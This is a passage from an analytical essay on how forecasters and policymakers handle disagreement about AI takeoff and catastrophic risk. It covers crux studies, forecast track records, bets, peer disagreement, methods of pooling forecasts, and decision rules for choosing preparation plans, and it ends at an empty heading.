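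A crux can narrow a disagreement much more when people interpret it in the same way. Suppose again that A and B both give a jump in the speed of AI research an 80% chance if a fast takeoff is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The gap between them, now 55 points, would grow to 68 points after a jump and shrink to 26 without one. Combining their forecasts by FRI's method gives an expected gap of 42 points, which is 23% smaller than the current one. Their crux does several times as well as the best one in the study, although its likelihood ratio is only 4.

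The sceptics' high confidence also made it harder for FRI's participants to find good cruxes. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%. And as FRI points out, if a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Answering some questions would, on average, widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at one in a billion, wouldn't move either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the answer would be expected to widen their gap by about 10%.

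Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower concern about catastrophe. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. When FRI asked how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Both groups were split. Some took explosive growth as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

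These scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One crux was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After an hour's thought about a version of the same question, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting point.

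Language models have a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast basketball games and other events many times, and asked them to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would differ on. The predictions matched the real differences less often than a random shuffle did. People may be better at predicting this about themselves. FRI can check in 2030, when most of its cruxes resolve and participants can compare how they said they would change their minds with how they actually did.

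### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these harms.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
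| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the total because each figure is a separate median.)

Both groups also expected "powerful AI", which outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But when FRI asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

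Much of this dispute about risk was therefore about takeoff. The sceptics expected a gap of centuries between powerful AI and AI that runs the world, because they thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy what they had built. This fits Cotra's suspicion about people who aren't alarmed by AGI, although the answers come from only 11 sceptics in 2023. The agreement over a thousand years is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on adding together different harms in different centuries and gives the groups nothing to observe in the next decade that would bring them closer.

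### Which premises people dispute

Twenty-two volunteers might disagree for unusual reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of arguments, taken from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break the arguments for 1,943 conclusions about AI into chains of premises, and sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. They then compared the chains of guests who reached opposite conclusions, including guests who had never spoken to each other.

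Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about relationships with AI.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that people's own AI assistants will protect them from hostile AI. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

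This supports FRI's conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly about values. It also explains why more data about current AI helps so little, since forecasters derive their likelihood ratios from the kind of causal claims that the guests dispute. One weakness of the method is that guests often leave such claims unstated, so the language models had to supply about a third of the causal premises. The guests might therefore not recognise some of the disagreements the models found. Koçak and colleagues did have two people check the chains of thirty speakers.

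### People who haven't made up their minds

Argument has much more effect on newcomers. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before the event with those they gave after it.

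The median estimate of the risk if AI development continued largely unimpeded rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with their estimates. After an hour of argument, newcomers gave higher estimates than experts. Newcomers may have had more to learn, but they may also have deferred to a confident speaker or felt some pressure to agree with him just after he had made his case. A talk by a sceptic might have moved them the other way. The audience had chosen to attend, the speaker helped to write the study, and nobody checked whether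 the change lasted.

Surveying the same experts repeatedly is a better way to test whether evidence changes their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for this purpose in November 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel's value depends on whether members understand the questions in the same way, which was a problem with an early question about progress by the end of 2030.

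The panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, since it included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. No option described less progress, but FRI replied that members only had to choose the best match. For software, at least, the objection now looks weak, because by METR's measure AI could handle week-long tasks a year later.

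A more serious objection was that FRI had asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A member who sees a 60% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose that scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it, could reasonably answer 60%, the average of the two cases, or 100%, the more likely one. FRI accepted the criticism and reworded its report in December 2025.

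Wording can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. In an earlier FRI survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Part of the gap between a sceptic who says 0.1% and one who says one in a billion may therefore come from how people express very small numbers.

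### Whose forecasts came true

A record of accurate forecasts might show whom to trust if debate can't settle who is right. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

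| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models would raise all four, so they aren't independent and the real figure is much lower. They still suggest that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

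But across all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

Accuracy had no significant correlation with people's views about long-term risks either, and the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone can do well on such questions by expecting little to change, but that helps little in judging whether an abrupt change is coming.

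The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected it.

The track record of *AI 2027* has been just as hard to interpret. Its forecast looked too fast in August 2025 and, on another measure, too slow in November 2026.

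### Why bets settle so little

A bet forces people to state their disagreement precisely and gives them something to lose if they are wrong. Christiano made a well-known bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt takeoff than Christiano does. In early 2022 they recorded their odds that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it less than 8%.

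Yudkowsky was closer, but the result favours him by only about two to one. Evidence of that strength would raise A's probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 75% and B's from 5% to about 10%, but only if both accepted that an early gold medal was twice as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. They might not, since AI could also have reached gold through the steady progress that Christiano expected.

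A bet is worth making only if the two sides give the same event different probabilities. A would give the jump in research speed described above a 56% chance, and B would give it a 23% chance. They could trade a ticket that pays $1 if the jump happens. At a price of 40 cents, A would expect to gain 16 cents by buying it, and B would expect to gain 17 cents by selling it. But if both gave an event a 90% chance, no price would attract them both, and the outcome wouldn't support one side's view over the other's.

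*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* found no strong disagreements about the near term at their July 2025 workshop. In a joint essay for Asterisk, they agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, thought high benchmark scores would be weak evidence of whether AI could do a job, while *AI 2027* treated some of the benchmarks as important evidence about when AI would automate its own development. Because the two sides agreed about the scores themselves, a bet on them could not have tested either belief.

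Suppose A bets B that a takeoff will happen. If A wins, the world may be changing so fast that B's money is worth little to A. B can get round this by paying A now, on condition that A repays a larger sum later if no takeoff has happened. A can then use the money while it still matters, but B has to trust A to repay it, possibly decades later.

The two camps may have more to bet on now. In the Asterisk essay, they all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect that an AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027, and Narayanan presumably thinks that is much less likely. To bet on this, they would have to agree on a test and find a judge with access to a company's internal records, as METR had at Anthropic.

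## How far to move toward those who disagree

Until a bet pays out, A and B can each also consider the fact that a capable person who has seen the same evidence disagrees with them. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone has reasoned about AI, not AI itself. *More Hope for Conciliationism* mentions a more dramatic case, in which people learn that they have taken a drug that distorts their reasoning. If disagreement counts as evidence too, A should drop below 60% and B should rise above 5% even before there are any new measurements. Aumann's theorem doesn't determine how far each should move, because it applies only to people with a common prior.

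### Splitting the difference

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the "equal weight view" that people should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. A peer is someone they would have thought, before working through the question, equally likely to be right if the two disagreed.

Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude, without checking any results, that their own judgement was better. Elga thinks this is absurd, so neither friend should start out favouring their own judgement.

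The philosopher David Christensen offers an apparent counterexample to the view. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first surely doesn't have to take $280 seriously. Elga replies that people should also consider the circumstances of the disagreement, and an answer that looks insane is usually wrong. But if the second friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been the mistaken one equally often in the past, they should still give the two answers equal weight. So if A and B each find the other's number ridiculous, that gives neither an advantage.

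In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer says 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although the first peer was right. If the evidence supports 30% and two peers mistakenly say 70% and 90%, both should move to 80%, and their confidence would count as reasonable merely because they had learned each other's opinions. On Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", peers should consider both the original evidence and the opinions each of them formed from it. A peer's opinion still matters, but the person who misread the evidence should move further.

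Kelly also argues that the equal weight view seems to require the strong assumption that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence. For a Bayesian, this means there is only one rational prior, which Aaronson and many others deny. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it.

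Kelly's view seems right in principle but is hard for A and B to use. Whichever of them read the evidence correctly may move less, but each believes they are the one who did. The view is more useful for deciding what an outsider should do. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only the opinions of a group of peers should weight them equally. A minister who can't assess takeoff models is close to that position, but A and B aren't, because they can assess the models.

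### Who counts as a peer

The philosopher Gary Gutting used "epistemic peer" for people equal in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly (2006) adds that peers must have had the same exposure to the evidence and arguments. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines peers as people who are equally likely to be right about the question. An employee who has read Anthropic's unredacted data isn't the peer of an outside economist by Kelly's test, but would be by Matheson's if the two were equally likely to be right about takeoff.

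People usually judge who is likely to be right by checking track records, but AGI hasn't arrived by any agreed test, so nobody has a record of predicting its date well. The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although the experts did better on AI. That result gives neither side a good reason to ignore the other, but it isn't enough to show that they are equally reliable about takeoff.

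Elga thinks people in complicated disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and they have also argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. If Beth seems wrong often enough, Ann should become *more* confident when she learns that Beth disagrees.

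A and B could say the same about each other, since they disagree about compute bottlenecks, research judgement and how quickly firms adopt technology. But if the takeoff dispute is about bottlenecks, and A dismisses B for being wrong about them, A has hardly set the dispute aside. Elga's reply explains why people with opposed theories don't defer to each other, but it does much less to justify their confidence, because B can use it equally well against A.

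A and B can move a long way without treating each other as full peers. If each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has the better model, and gives the other's forecast a 20% weight, A's forecast falls from 60% to 49% and B's rises from 5% to 16%. The gap shrinks from 55 points to 33.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord makes a similar argument about dates in *Broad Timelines*. He says smart, informed people disagree too much for anyone to be justified in a narrow range of years. A narrow range implies that dissenting peers are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, when by his account "that actually happens half the time". Many of them also work in other fields and know things that no single forecaster could assess. His own forecast is accordingly broad, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

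The claim about "half the time" is true of two experts picked at random, but A may have reasons to trust one expert over another. Ord's conclusion follows from a much weaker assumption, though. Suppose someone is sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, but allows a 20% chance that a dissenter understands the matter better. If the dissenter gives a 60% chance that it will take more than 20 years, the first person should give that outcome at least a 12% chance. Their 80% interval must then extend beyond 20 years, because it leaves out only 10% at each end.

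Ord also points out that the experts' distributions are broad and already overlap. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and covered many of the same years. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable approach. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord said that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from nine months to 14 years. A reader commenting on the Forethought essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence had run from 2027 to 2195.

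Ord suspects that some apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, another that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and Ord believes both claims.

But overlapping curves can still give very different probabilities for the years that matter most. In the interview, Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and put Kokotajlo's median at about four years, though Ord's milestone may be more demanding. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that the AI Futures Project had modelled fast scenarios much more carefully than slow ones, so its long tails might mean little more than "we don't know". The tails can also include different outcomes. Ord's includes governments banning the technology, while many forecasters estimate only when companies could build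 it if nobody stopped them.

Broad probability distributions help less with disagreement about takeoff than about dates. A forecaster can partly agree with both camps on dates by putting some probability on 2028 and some on 2050. Whether a fast takeoff is coming is a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who expects one can take a skeptic's view into account only by lowering their probability.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

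The simplest pooled forecast is the average of the two probabilities:

(60% + 5%) / 2 = 32.5%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which the Forecasting Research Institute used to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts. A's odds are 1.5 and B's are about 0.053:

√(1.5 × 0.053) ≈ 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%

The average is correct for someone who thinks exactly one of the two forecasters has the right model and gives each an even chance. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks both are interpreting the same evidence, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. With this method, A's odds are 5.3 times the pooled odds, which are 5.3 times B's.

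The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, discusses a popular requirement that pooling forecasts and then updating should give the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. Geometric pooling meets this requirement. If A and B both accept a likelihood ratio of 4 for the new evidence, their pooled probability becomes 53% in either order. Averaging doesn't meet it, since the result is 52% if A and B update first but 66% if they average first.

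The order matters because new evidence can also show who is the better forecaster. Suppose we observe the jump in research speed, to which A gave a 56% chance and B gave 23%. Someone who had trusted their models equally should now put 71% of that trust in A's. Averaging before updating accounts for this shift, but averaging the updated forecasts with equal weights does not. Yang therefore questions whether the requirement is desirable. In one of Yang's examples, Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and 10% of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When some outbreak occurs, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Giving them equal weight at this point would ignore the fact that Alice had considered any outbreak unlikely.

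Geometric pooling can also change a probability that the forecasters agree on. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving before 2030, 1% in the 2030s and 50% later, while another gives 1%, 49% and 50%. Both give "later" a 50% chance, and averaging their forecasts keeps it at 50%. Geometric pooling across the three periods raises it to 78%, because each of the earlier periods has one forecaster who almost rules it out.

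For A and B, the average is probably the better choice, because their rival theories of how AI research works are more like two models, one of them roughly right, than two noisy readings of the same thermometer. But the 32.5% figure depends on trusting both theories equally, which the arithmetic doesn't justify.

### Shared sources and selected experts

The case for deferring to a crowd depends on its members having thought independently. Elga argues that if 99 peers independently reach one answer to a sum and you reach another, you should trust theirs. But AI forecasters mostly read the same METR graphs, try the same models and talk to each other. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts came to expect AGI later than they had a year before, and that opinion shifted again within months. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same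 news, but if that news was misleading, they would all have been wrong in the same way.

If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average forecast is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 99 forecasters is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

Deference makes the problem worse. Suppose A moves halfway to B's 5% and publishes the result, 32.5%. A newcomer who averages the two published numbers gets about 19%, and has unknowingly given B's original opinion three times the weight of A's. One reader of the Forethought essay, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others, to avoid such "deference cascades". More forecasters should do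 this, and could also publish the number they reach after deferring. But the reader admitted that it is hard to separate an independent view from deference, because their own views came from talking to many people.

Even if experts on AI timelines make independent mistakes, they aren't a representative sample. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have a strong reason to make a career of studying it, while people who think it is a century away tend to work on something else. Surveying AI researchers in general partly avoids this problem, but may include many people who have given the question little thought. An earlier review of expert opinion on the blog Cold Takes found signs of this. Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for the accuracy of their short-term predictions.

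Ord would consult economists and psychologists as well as AI specialists, because forecasting when AI will replace workers requires knowledge of work and people. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how many of each to include. The table shows what happens to the pooled forecast when a third person joins A and B.

| Forecasters | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
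| A and B | 32.5% | 22% |
| A, B and someone at 60% | 42% | 33% |
| A, B and someone at 5% | 23% | 14% |
| A, B and someone at one in a billion | 22% | 0.04% |

One very confident sceptic can almost entirely determine the geometric mean, even though people are notoriously bad at expressing tiny probabilities. The arithmetic mean barely changes if a sceptic says one in a billion instead of 5%, but it depends heavily on how many people from each camp are sampled. If A had two like-minded colleagues, counting all three separately would raise the average with B from 32.5% to 46%, even if the colleagues had just adopted A's model.

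### The model behind the number

A pooled forecast also leaves out why the forecasters believe what they do. In another of Yang's examples, two doctors put the probability that a patient is healthy at 90% and 80% after a test. A reader can't tell from those numbers whether the test reassured the doctors, worried them or made no difference. Likewise, a reader can't tell from the pooled 32.5% what a jump in the speed of AI research would mean, and neither A nor B believes that number.

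Forecasters can combine the models instead. Suppose A still thinks the jump has an 80% chance of happening if a fast takeoff is coming and 20% if it isn't, while B thinks it has a 20% chance either way. Someone who trusts both models equally at first would begin at 32.5%, rise to 64% if the jump happened and fall to 13% if it didn't. The change would come partly from A's forecast moving and partly from trusting one model more than the other, since B's forecast would stay at 5% throughout. The 32.5% alone would not be enough to work out the 64% or the 13%.

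## Ranking plans when the probabilities are disputed

A and B can agree on what to do without sharing a forecast or accepting a pooled one. A precaution whose downsides are small compared with the harm it might prevent can be worth taking even if that harm is fairly unlikely. Suppose A and B have the same values and accept these illustrative payoffs, which compare two levels of preparation with doing nothing.

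| Plan | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | +10 | −1 |
| Partial preparation | +7 | −0.3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected payoffs are:

full preparation = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

partial preparation = 7p − 0.3(1 − p) = 7.3p − 0.3

waiting = 0

Full preparation therefore beats waiting when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Partial preparation beats waiting when p is above about 4%, and full preparation beats partial when p is above about 19%.

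| Forecaster | Full | Partial | Waiting | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0 | Full, partial, waiting |
| B (5%) | −0.45 | 0.065 | 0 | Partial, waiting, full |

Although their forecasts are 55 percentage points apart, A and B already agree that partial preparation is better than waiting. B would also prefer full preparation to waiting if B's odds rose from 1/19 to 1/10, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. With a ratio of about 4.4, B would rank all three plans as A does, but reaching A's current 60% would require a ratio of 28.5.

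Deference could have a similar effect. If B gives A's forecast a 20% weight and moves to 16%, B will rank full preparation above waiting without any new evidence. A minister who pools the two forecasts doesn't need to choose between pooling methods, because full preparation ranks first whether the pooled forecast is 32.5% or 22%.

However, B only slightly prefers partial preparation to waiting. B would switch to waiting after seeing evidence 1.23 times as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one, or if the cost of partial preparation rose from 0.3 to 0.37.

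The agreement also depends on the first steps providing a large share of the benefit for a small share of the cost. In the table, partial preparation gets 70% of the benefit for 30% of the cost. If it instead got half the benefit for half the cost, it would beat waiting only when full preparation did, and B would rank the plans in the opposite order to A. The table also treats waiting as doing nothing and leaves out the value of learning more before deciding.

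### Plans that win under every forecast

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation altogether. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can work them out from the rules, but they argue that forecasters of AI risk have nothing comparable. They want policymakers to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

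Decision theorists call the strict version of this idea dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. Nobody needs a forecast to reject a dominated plan. For example, a plan that scores +6 in a fast takeoff and −0.5 in a slow one is worse than partial preparation in both cases. But none of the three plans in the table dominates another. Even partial preparation does slight harm if takeoff is slow. Most serious precautions have some downside if they turn out to be unnecessary, so dominance can rule out wasteful plans but rarely helps to choose between good ones.

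A less demanding method keeps every probability that people take seriously, say from 5% to 60%. It ranks one plan above another only if its expected payoff is higher at every probability in that range. Expected payoffs are linear in the probability, so checking the two ends is enough. Partial preparation beats waiting at both 5% and 60%, so it ranks higher. Full preparation beats the other two plans at 60% but loses to them at 5%, so the method can't rank it against either.

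This method can easily stop producing rankings as more forecasters are included. A third forecaster who gave a probability of 4% would very slightly prefer waiting to partial preparation, and the method would then rank none of the plans. Widening the range of forecasts can only remove rankings. Someone therefore has to decide whose forecasts to take seriously, which is also the main difficulty with averaging them.

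### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is the best available payoff in that future minus the plan's own payoff. Planners who follow the rule choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial preparation | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
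| Waiting | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule selects full preparation, which B thinks is worse than doing nothing. It would select the same plan even if A and B both gave a fast takeoff a one-in-a-million chance. This makes it a poor way to settle a dispute between people who have forecasts, even ones they don't trust much.

Adding a plan that A and B both rank last can also change the rule's choice. Suppose the new plan is to speed up AI development without safeguards, which has a value of +2.5 in a slow takeoff and −60 in a fast one. Because it is the best plan for a slow takeoff, it raises every other plan's regret there by 2.5. The largest regret is now 3.5 for full preparation and still 3 for partial preparation, so the rule switches to partial preparation.

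Adding a future can also change which plan ranks first under minimax regret. Suppose a critic adds one in which preparation backfires by concentrating power, with payoffs of −12 for full preparation, −2 for partial preparation and zero for waiting. Partial preparation then ranks first, however unlikely that future is, so whoever lists the futures has a lot of influence over the decision.

A more cautious rule, maximin, chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the original table that plan is waiting, which always scores 0 because the table measures gains and losses relative to it. If an unprepared world would lose 20 in a fast takeoff, counting that loss makes the worst cases −20 for waiting, −13 for partial preparation and −10 for full preparation, so maximin chooses full preparation. Expected payoffs and regret would still rank the plans as before, because the same 20 is subtracted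 from all three plans' payoffs in a fast takeoff.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more practical method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that planners usually settle on a best forecast and then look for the best response to it. If people dispute the forecast, they may argue about it indefinitely or choose a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan and looks for the futures in which the plan would fail.

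The participants first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and use statistics to find the conditions under which a plan succeeds or fails. The participants can then improve the plan and test it again, or decide that better protection isn't worth it. They also ask what they would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. To prefer full preparation to waiting, they would have to believe that a fast takeoff is more than 9% likely.

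In 2007, RAND tested a Southern California agency's long-range water plan, which had not considered climate change. The plan failed to meet its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 simulated cases. It failed only when three things happened together: precipitation declined, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If the agency checked its supplies every five years and corrected any large shortfall, the plan failed in about 30 cases. Some extra early investment reduced that to 25, and the agency chose this version. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis helped build support for the chosen plan even among people who were doubtful about climate change.

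In a second case, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and two government agencies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND used the method to vary 17 assumptions. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. With almost any other assumption, the guarantee saved money. People with a wide range of views about the risk of terrorism could therefore support the same policy.

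These are RAND's own accounts of its successes, and AI takeoff is a harder subject. Analysts can test a plan against rival takeoff models, but not against a danger that every model leaves out. The results also depend on how failure is defined. The water agency set its threshold at a cost 20% above its best estimate, and a different threshold would have changed the counts.

A deeper problem with counting futures is that 120 failures in 200 cases mean a 60% chance of failure only if the cases are equally likely. Likewise, full preparation is the best of the three plans for about 81% of the possible values of p, but choosing it for that reason would mean treating every value as equally plausible, which B certainly wouldn't accept.

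Robust satisficing is the rule of choosing a plan that does acceptably well across many futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether its appeal comes from hidden probabilities of this kind, and why people should settle for an acceptable plan when they could look for the best one. Suppose A and B will accept any plan that can't lose more than 0.5. Partial preparation and waiting both pass, so the rule doesn't favor partial preparation, even though A and B both think it is better. If they also require a gain of at least 5 in a fast takeoff, only partial preparation passes, and if they require a gain of 8, no plan does.

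*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* considers whether robust decision making might be a new criterion for what makes a decision right. The method is easier to defend as a way to find which assumptions a decision depends on, as in the insurance case. People still have to judge how plausible those assumptions are.

Some researchers have started to apply this thinking to AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that organisations that can't agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond to a particular danger. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies,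 cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file such plans in advance.

Preparation usually requires many organisations to act. The payoff table doesn't show this problem, but the registry addresses it. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, each expected less from the others, so investment collapsed even though they preferred to cooperate. A and B might likewise rank the plans identically and still fail to prepare if neither expects the other to contribute.

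### When the payoffs are in dispute

All these methods need payoffs, and people dispute those too. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too little for AGI would cost far more than preparing too much. The payoff table builds this in, with a gain of 10 from full preparation in a fast takeoff and a loss of only 1 in a slow one. More generally, full preparation beats waiting when:

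p > cost if slow / (cost if slow + benefit if fast)

With a benefit of 10,000 and a cost of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. The costs are also easy to underestimate. Premature rules might favour large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. With a benefit of 10, increasing the cost of full preparation in a slow takeoff from 1 to 5 raises the threshold from 9% to 33%.

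People may not even agree on whether a policy helps or harms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence. But they think it would also concentrate the market and cause many applications to share the same weaknesses. With limited exceptions, they expect such measures to make AI risks worse in the long run. If full preparation consists of nonproliferation and would do harm even in a fast takeoff, then waiting is better whether takeoff is fast or slow, and stronger evidence for a fast takeoff would be no reason to adopt nonproliferation.

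Suppose two officials both accept the pooled forecast of 32.5%. The first also accepts the original payoffs, which give full preparation an expected payoff of 2.6 and partial preparation 2.1. The second expects preparation to work half as well, with gains of 5 for full preparation and 3.5 for partial, and expects larger losses in a slow takeoff, of 5 and 2. Full preparation then has an expected payoff of −1.75 and partial preparation −0.21. The two officials rank the plans in opposite orders, although they have the same values and forecast.

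For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between worldviews. Partial preparation is a good compromise in the original table because everyone agrees on which way each payoff goes. But when one side thinks a policy is dangerous, adopting half of it may satisfy nobody.

### Hedging and leverage

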